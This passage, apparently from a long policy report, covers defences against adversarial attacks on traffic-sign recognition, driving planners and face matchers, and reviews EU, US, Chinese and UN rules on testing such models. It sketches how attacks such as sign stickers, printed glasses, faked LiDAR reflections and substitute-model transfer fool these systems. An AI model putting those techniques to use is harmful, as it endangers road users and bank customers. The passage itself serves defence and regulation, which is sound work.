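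Training the ResNet-50 on masked signs raised the certified share to 60.0%. With the defence running, accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The tests used only digital patches, and a 2.4% patch is small. The two printed bars that misled four classifiers in an earlier experiment covered about 19% of the sign, so this guarantee would not have applied to them.

These percentages describe labelled test pictures. When a car meets a new sign, there is no correct label to check against, so its software cannot determine whether the guarantee applies. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify a picture in which a patch has already fooled the underlying model. Their method certified 35.1% of such pictures on ImageNet, with patches covering about 0.5% of the image. It needs up to four masks at once. Certifying 50,000 images took 34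 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres.

A defence can also raise an alarm, which is easier than correcting the model's answer. *HiCert* (2025), a certified detector tested on traffic signs and other pictures, does this. But an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose, and a driverless car still has to decide what to do. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) extends masking to object detectors. It runs the detector on many partly covered copies of the picture, merges the results, and can guarantee that a patch will not hide certain objects.

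Masking looks less promising for face matchers. Printed glasses stretch across the face, and masks large enough to cover them would also hide the eyes.

### Several sensors and a safe stop

A car can also limit the damage when one of its models is wrong. Suppose an attack fools the camera 90% of the time and the LiDAR 50% of the time, independently. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker can hide a real obstacle 45% of the time but can create a false one 95% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the two figures swap. Adding the second sensor therefore makes one kind of attack harder and the other easier, so the designer has to decide which error is worse.

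A vehicle's cameras and LiDAR may not fail independently. Gupta and Passerone describe how Cao and colleagues attacked both at once in 2021 with 3D-printed objects. An object's shape affects both its appearance and how it reflects laser pulses, so an attacker can look for one shape that misleads both sensors.

A later attack by Hallyburton and colleagues exploits a single camera's poor ability to judge distance. The attacker adds false laser reflections in line with a real car but at a different distance, so the camera image still appears to match them. They tested the attack on five models that combine camera and laser data in three different ways. Other researchers made a single patch that hid pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared cameras. Combining sensors still makes an attack harder to prepare, but these results show that two sensors cannot be treated as independent checks.

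A map's speed limits don't depend on roadside signs, so a map entry of 35 mph would have contradicted the 85 mph reading caused by McAfee's taped sign. But a map may not show a temporary limit at roadworks, so a car that always trusts its map could drive too fast past the workers. Checking signs over time has a similar weakness. Commercial cars remember signs they have detected, which protects against attacks that hide signs but makes false signs more effective.

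A safety check adds little protection if it relies on the same information as the model it checks. Two of the four planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked were trained to score each path for collision risk and staying on the road. Those scores came from the same image features as the rest of the planner, so the altered images distorted them too. None of the four planners had an independent check on the chosen path. Such a check could be as simple as a rule that brakes if the LiDAR detects anything on the path within stopping distance. This rule has no weights to hide, though an attacker with a laser could still interfere with it.

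When its sources of information disagree, a car can slow down, alert the driver or pull over. An attacker may exploit this to stop cars, and stopping in a fast motorway lane is dangerous. On a city street, a needless stop usually does less harm than missing a pedestrian, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms there.

### Limiting what one face match can do

A bank can require a second factor, such as a secret key stored on the customer's phone. An attacker using MasterFace would then also need the phone of each customer whose face they matched. The second factor protects existing accounts better than new ones, because a new customer has no registered phone yet. The Hong Kong fraudsters opened new accounts and applied for loans, so this defence might not have stopped them.

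The bank can also limit what a face match authorises. It might let a customer see her balance after a match but ask for more proof before she sends a large sum to a new recipient. This reduces the harm from each false match but does not change how often false matches occur.

Human review catches some errors that a matcher misses. People saw little resemblance between the victims and the artificial faces that matched Amazon's templates. Reviewers are less reliable when the software has searched a large gallery for lookalikes, because even the wrong candidates will resemble the person. Police therefore need evidence that does not come from the face, such as proof of where a suspect was at the time. A witness who picks out a photograph that the software supplied is not fully independent of the search.

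### Changing the model when a key would be easier to change

If a model leaks, its owner can train a new one, but how much this helps depends on how different the new model is. Bouzidi and colleagues' attacks on driving planners and Kim and colleagues' attacks on face matchers were both least effective against the models that differed most from the one used to prepare the attacks. If a company retrains the same architecture on the same photographs, many old attacks will probably keep working.

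Even a completely new design may not prevent attacks. Gupta and Passerone cite work by Liu and Hu, who designed an object that misled seven 3D detection models while seeing only each model's final answer.

A car maker could also give different cars different models. If it used four models in equal numbers, and an altered sign fooled only one of them, three quarters of its cars would read the sign correctly. This would do more to limit a mass attack than to protect any one driver. An attacker who did not care which cars were fooled would still succeed, and the maker would have to test and maintain four models.

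Choosing a model at random for each picture helps only if no single change to the picture fools most of the models, and the transfer results give little reason to rely on that. The choice is secret, like a key, and changes every time, but an attacker may not need to know it. Athalye and colleagues knew only which random choices were possible in the defences they broke, and looked for changes that worked on average. An attacker could do the same with a set of models.

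### Open and closed testing

Outsiders have broken many published defences, and this is the best evidence for open testing. Specialists had designed and tested those defences, and other specialists had reviewed them before publication. A company that tests a secret defence with its own staff has fewer people looking for mistakes and no obvious reason to expect better results.

The argument for keeping tests closed is that secrecy can slow attackers down during the months a company may need to fix a fault in a deployed model. The best evidence for this is the four-car test, in which most attacks failed, though probably partly because of the cars' design.

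The broken defences mainly show the value of publishing the method, but hiding the weights delays attackers. A company can therefore publish how its defence works and let outsiders attack it on models they have trained themselves, while keeping its own weights private. It loses little by publishing, because a defence that fails once people understand it would not have lasted anyway.

Someone outside the company still has to test the actual model, because a sound method can perform badly on a particular task, as PatchCleanser did on traffic signs. The testers need the weights, the code and time to design an attack for that system, because running AutoAttack is not enough. Even then, it is only modestly reassuring if a few testers find nothing, because an attacker needs just one method that they missed. A certified result is easier to confirm, because one tester with the weights can run every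 pair of masks on a set of test pictures and count how many pictures the guarantee covers.

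## What laws and standards require

A company has little commercial reason to give outsiders its model's weights for attack testing, so whether outsiders test the actual model depends largely on the law. No law in the European Union, the United States or China requires companies to publish their face matchers or driving models. Most rules require companies to assess risks, keep intruders out and document their work, but let them decide whether to test their own models by attacking them.

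### The AI Act covers watch lists but not bank logins

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, is unusual in naming adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour, and their makers must take measures against adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks "where appropriate". The article does not define a confidentiality attack, but the term fits both model extraction and model inversion.

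Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify what share of attacks a system must withstand or how to test this, and only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and those of machine learning research. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. A shadow across the nose and an attacker's pattern printed on a pair of glasses both change the pixels a face matcher receives, so a vendor could test shadows thoroughly and wrongly believe that it had also dealt with the glasses.

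Article 15 applies to a face recognition system only if the Act lists its use as high-risk. The list includes identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, as police do with a watch list. It also includes sorting people by sensitive traits and reading their emotions. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be.

The supplier of a police watch list will therefore have to consider people who avoid recognition, but the supplier of a bank login has no Article 15 duty to consider impersonators like the fraudsters in Shanghai and Hong Kong. EU payment law fills part of this gap by normally requiring banks to check two independent factors before an online payment. If one factor is a face, the software must have a very low probability of accepting the wrong person.

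Article 15 does not apply yet, even to watch lists. The EU postponed it in July 2026, days before biometric systems were due to comply. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the deadline for biometrics, among other uses, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 to give the EU time to finish technical standards and set up national authorities. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Systems already on sale by the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

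### Face data and remote identity checks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to face recognition in both bank logins and watch lists. An ordinary photograph is personal data, and it becomes biometric data, which is subject to stricter rules, when software processes it to identify someone. Those rules cover face templates, so a company generally needs the person's explicit consent, or another narrow legal ground, to use them. It must protect the data in proportion to the risk, test that protection regularly, and report within 72 hours any leak that puts people at risk. The GDPR mentions encryption but does not specify which attacks companies must test for. Attackers can turn a stolen template back into a recognisable face, so a company would struggle to argue that losing a database of templates was harmless.

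A trained model can itself count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. The board lists membership inference and model inversion among the attacks that developers should test, which comes closer to requiring tests by attack than most security rules do. It also distinguishes between a model that only employees can reach and one that is open to the public, so keeping a model secret counts somewhat in a company's favor. Secrecy should count for very little when the model is inside a phone app, because researchers have often copied such models.

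China's measures on face recognition, in force since 1 June 2025, normally require companies to keep face data on the device that collected it. Companies may not make face recognition the only way to verify somebody if another method would work, and anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 people must file details with the authorities. The measures require encryption and access control but no tests with adversarial examples. Keeping face data on the device limits the damage when somebody breaks into a server, but it also encourages companies to run the matcher on the device, where the owner may be able to copy it.

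The most detailed public rules for remote identity checks are NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, published in their current version in 2025. US federal agencies must follow them, and many companies choose to. NIST assumes that an attacker can get a picture of anyone's face, so a service may accept a face at login only together with a physical device the customer holds. A service that enrols people remotely by comparing faces must detect presentation attacks and take steps against injection attacks, such as looking for virtual cameras and generated video.

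These guidelines require testing with attacks, because vendors must measure their detection under the international standard that defines liveness error rates. But the usual test attacks are photographs, screens and masks, and the guidelines don't require testers to calculate an attack pattern from the model's weights.

Standards for injection attacks came later. In 2024, the European standards body CEN published a specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing whether a system detects false video fed in behind the camera. ISO started its own project on the subject, ISO/IEC 25456. These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

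### Vehicles and the threats their makers must consider

Cars fall mainly outside the AI Act because the EU already had a system that requires manufacturers to get an authority's approval for each type of car before selling it. The Act only requires the Commission to take Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements into account when it next writes technical rules for vehicles. The Commission's current rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), include a section on cyber security.

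No vehicle rule in force in the EU, China or the United States requires a test with adversarial examples. The most important of these rules is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which governments agreed through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the car security company VicOne. Manufacturers must run a certified system for managing cyber risk throughout a vehicle's life, assess the risks of each vehicle type, and test their own security measures.

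UNECE's regulation also contains a list of threats that every manufacturer must consider, each with a countermeasure. Several match attacks that researchers or thieves have carried out:

| Threat in the regulation | Listed countermeasure | Matching case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff misuse their access to servers | Controls against insiders | Levandowski's downloads |
| Someone extracts proprietary software | Access control | Copying a driving model |
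| Someone extracts cryptographic keys | Secure key storage | The TU Berlin attack on Tesla's computer |
| Personal data leaks when a car changes hands | Good practice in storing data | The previous owner's deleted video |
| Someone interferes with sensors | Controls on systems with remote access | Laser attacks on LiDAR |
| Someone manipulates what a sensor collects | Measures against unauthorised access | An altered road sign, at a stretch |

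The regulation covers the protection of secrets well, but the last two countermeasures do little against an attacker who uses a laser or a sticker and never gains access to the car. The regulation's example of a manipulated sensor is a magnet held near the gearbox, and it does not mention machine learning or adversarial examples.

A conscientious manufacturer should still consider altered signs, because the risk assessment has to include "any other relevant risk", and the manufacturer must find a different countermeasure where the listed one is not enough. The regulation suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help. But the approval authority tests only a sample of the measures and concentrates on the risks that the manufacturer rates as high. If the manufacturer rates altered signs as a low risk, probably nobody will test for them.

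The perception model may also come from a supplier. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that in the United Kingdom, only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval, and it has to identify its suppliers' risks and pass security requirements down to them. This will be difficult for a manufacturer that has never seen the model's weights.

### How secrecy can lower a risk score

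Many manufacturers assess these risks with ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for managing cyber risk from a vehicle's design to the end of its life. UNECE's regulation does not require it and cites it only in a footnote about what approval staff should know. The standard's guidance includes a points system for how difficult an attack is:

$$\text{difficulty} = \text{time} + \text{expertise} + \text{knowledge} + \text{opportunity} + \text{equipment}$$

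Suppose an expert (6 points) needs up to a month (4) to design a sticker for a stop sign, using ordinary equipment (0), and can easily reach the sign (1). If public information is enough, knowledge adds no points, and the total of 11 is rated as high feasibility under the guidance. If the attack needs strictly confidential information, knowledge adds 11 points for the same sticker and car. The total rises to 22, and the feasibility drops to low, two steps down on a four-level scale.

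The higher score would be wrong for an attack prepared on a substitute model. Morgulis and colleagues, for example, fooled a production car without using any confidential information. An assessor who considers how well the company guards its model, rather than what the attack requires, will underestimate the risk. The points are only guidance, and a manufacturer may use another method, but any method that counts the attacker's knowledge can lead to the same mistake.

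UNECE's regulation requires encryption modules to follow consensus standards, and a manufacturer that uses anything else has to justify it. A secret home-made cipher would therefore raise questions during approval. No similar rule discourages a manufacturer from relying on a secret neural network.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, calls for developers to make an evidence-backed argument that an AI component is safe enough. Robustness is one of the properties they should consider. However, the specification deals mainly with accidental failures and leaves sabotage to the cybersecurity standards.

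### New rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions. The first, UN Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. The second version is a template that countries including the United States and China can turn into national law. A country that decides not to do so must give its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

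Both versions apply to systems that do all the driving, at least under certain conditions. Driver assistance, such as the Autopilot in George McGee's Tesla, falls under other rules. Under the main test described in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this in a safety case, a documented argument with supporting evidence, which an authority or an appointed assessor reviews. The rules rely more on this document, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

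Regulators could still apply the comparison with a human driver to altered signs. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives past performs worse than the driver it is supposed to match. Regulators also check whether the manufacturer has covered reasonably foreseeable conditions, and after years of published attacks a manufacturer can hardly call such a sign unforeseeable. But the rules do not state this conclusion, so an authority has to argue for it.

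The proposed reporting rule has a similar weakness. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a control unit that affects safety. An altered road sign leaves the control unit intact, so a manufacturer could reasonably think it had nothing to report.

China's mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. It sets out more tests than UNECE's regulation, but they address break-ins to a car's electronics or communications rather than attacks that change what its cameras see. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a separate Chinese standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

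The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. However, from model year 2027, a Commerce Department rule bans the sale of cars whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia. The department is concerned that a foreign government could order a company to misuse its access. The rule sets no standard for how well the software resists attack, so it bans a Chinese model even if a permitted American one is easier to fool with a sticker.

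The clearest official mention of the problem is in NHTSA's voluntary cybersecurity best practices of 2022, in which the agency advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, interference with LiDAR and false detections by machine learning. NHTSA is now updating its separate voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the update, on subjects from work zones to crashworthiness, and none is named for cybersecurity. The public can comment until July 2027.

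### What the law allows researchers to do

Trade secret law encourages companies to hide their models, because a company loses protection if it publishes the secret or fails to take reasonable steps to keep it. But in the United States, people may lawfully learn a trade secret by reverse engineering a product they have bought. EU law also lets people take apart and test a product they lawfully possess, unless a valid contract forbids it, as many software licences do. These rules do not protect an employee who copies files before leaving, as Levandowski did.

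Copyright law can stop researchers from breaking the encryption that hides a model. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, even on their own devices. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and the current one for good-faith security research runs until October 2027. To qualify, researchers must have acquired the device lawfully or have its owner's permission, work in a way that avoids harm, and use the results mainly to improve security.

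This exemption helps a researcher who decrypts her own car's software, but it covers only computer programs, and it is not settled whether a file of learned weights is one. It also does not allow her to distribute the tools she used. The company can still sue her for breach of contract, and prosecutors can still apply computer crime laws, although the US Justice Department has told them since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers. Someone who only queries a cloud service usually does not bypass any technical protection. Her main obstacle is the company's terms of service, which the exemption does not override.

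Car manufacturers cannot always restrict access on security grounds. EU law bars them from adding their own cybersecurity conditions when independent repairers request diagnostic data, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. However, access to a car's fault codes is very different from access to the weights of its models.

### Filing secrets with an authority

Approval authorities can see more than researchers can. To get approval under UNECE's regulation, a manufacturer must give the authority enough information for its checks, even if that information is secret know-how, and the authority must keep it confidential. The manufacturer may keep additional material on its own premises, but must open it to inspection and keep it available for at least ten years after production ends. If the authority receives too little information to judge the car's security, it must refuse approval.

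The AI Act goes further in one respect, because it lets an outside body that assesses a biometric system ask for the trained model and its parameters. The body can do so only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Many systems may never face such a request, because a supplier that follows the EU's official technical standards can choose to assess its own system.

Confidential filing can also settle disputes with individuals. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a company withholding an explanation because of trade secrets must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The New Jersey Supreme Court took much the same approach to source code a year later.

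In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In 2026, it asked to renew this requirement in a shorter form that it says focuses on safety-critical information. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details from the public, including their descriptions of the crash.

The argument against wider disclosure is that each file sent to a regulator creates another copy that could be stolen. An authority that collected the model weights for every car on the market would be an attractive target. A thief could use the weights to design attacks that exploit how a car's model recognizes road signs.

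The argument for inspection is that an authority that sees only documents has to trust the applicant. Even an honest applicant can be wrong. Tesla was wrong about its own records in the Benavides case, and a risk assessment or safety case can contain the same kind of mistake.

Inspection on the manufacturer's premises largely addresses both concerns, and UNECE's regulation already allows it. Inspectors could attack the model there and leave with only the results, so the authority would never hold a copy. But no rule requires them to do this, and many could not. The regulation requires approval authorities to employ people with cyber security skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, but does not mention expertise in neural networks.

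In October 2026 Japan raised concerns at the UN about the "black-box nature" of end-to-end driving networks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It said that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident because they cannot follow how such a network reached its decision. Filing requirements will not solve this problem, because a network's decisions can be hard to follow even with access to its weights. Inspectors can still measure how often an attack works, even if they cannot explain why.

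Other governments have proposals that could reduce what inspectors see. The Netherlands suggested that authorities audit how a company manages its AI instead of testing the AI in each product and reapproving each updated model. This would be cheaper and would keep up with software that changes every few weeks, but a well-run company can still ship a model that a sticker can defeat, so such an audit is a poor replacement for testing the model with attacks. The United Kingdom examined whether suppliers could get approval for a driving system separately from the car, and listed withheld information as a possible problem. Final drafts of the next amendments to the UN rules are not due until January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a compulsory international test with adversarial examples is probably years away.
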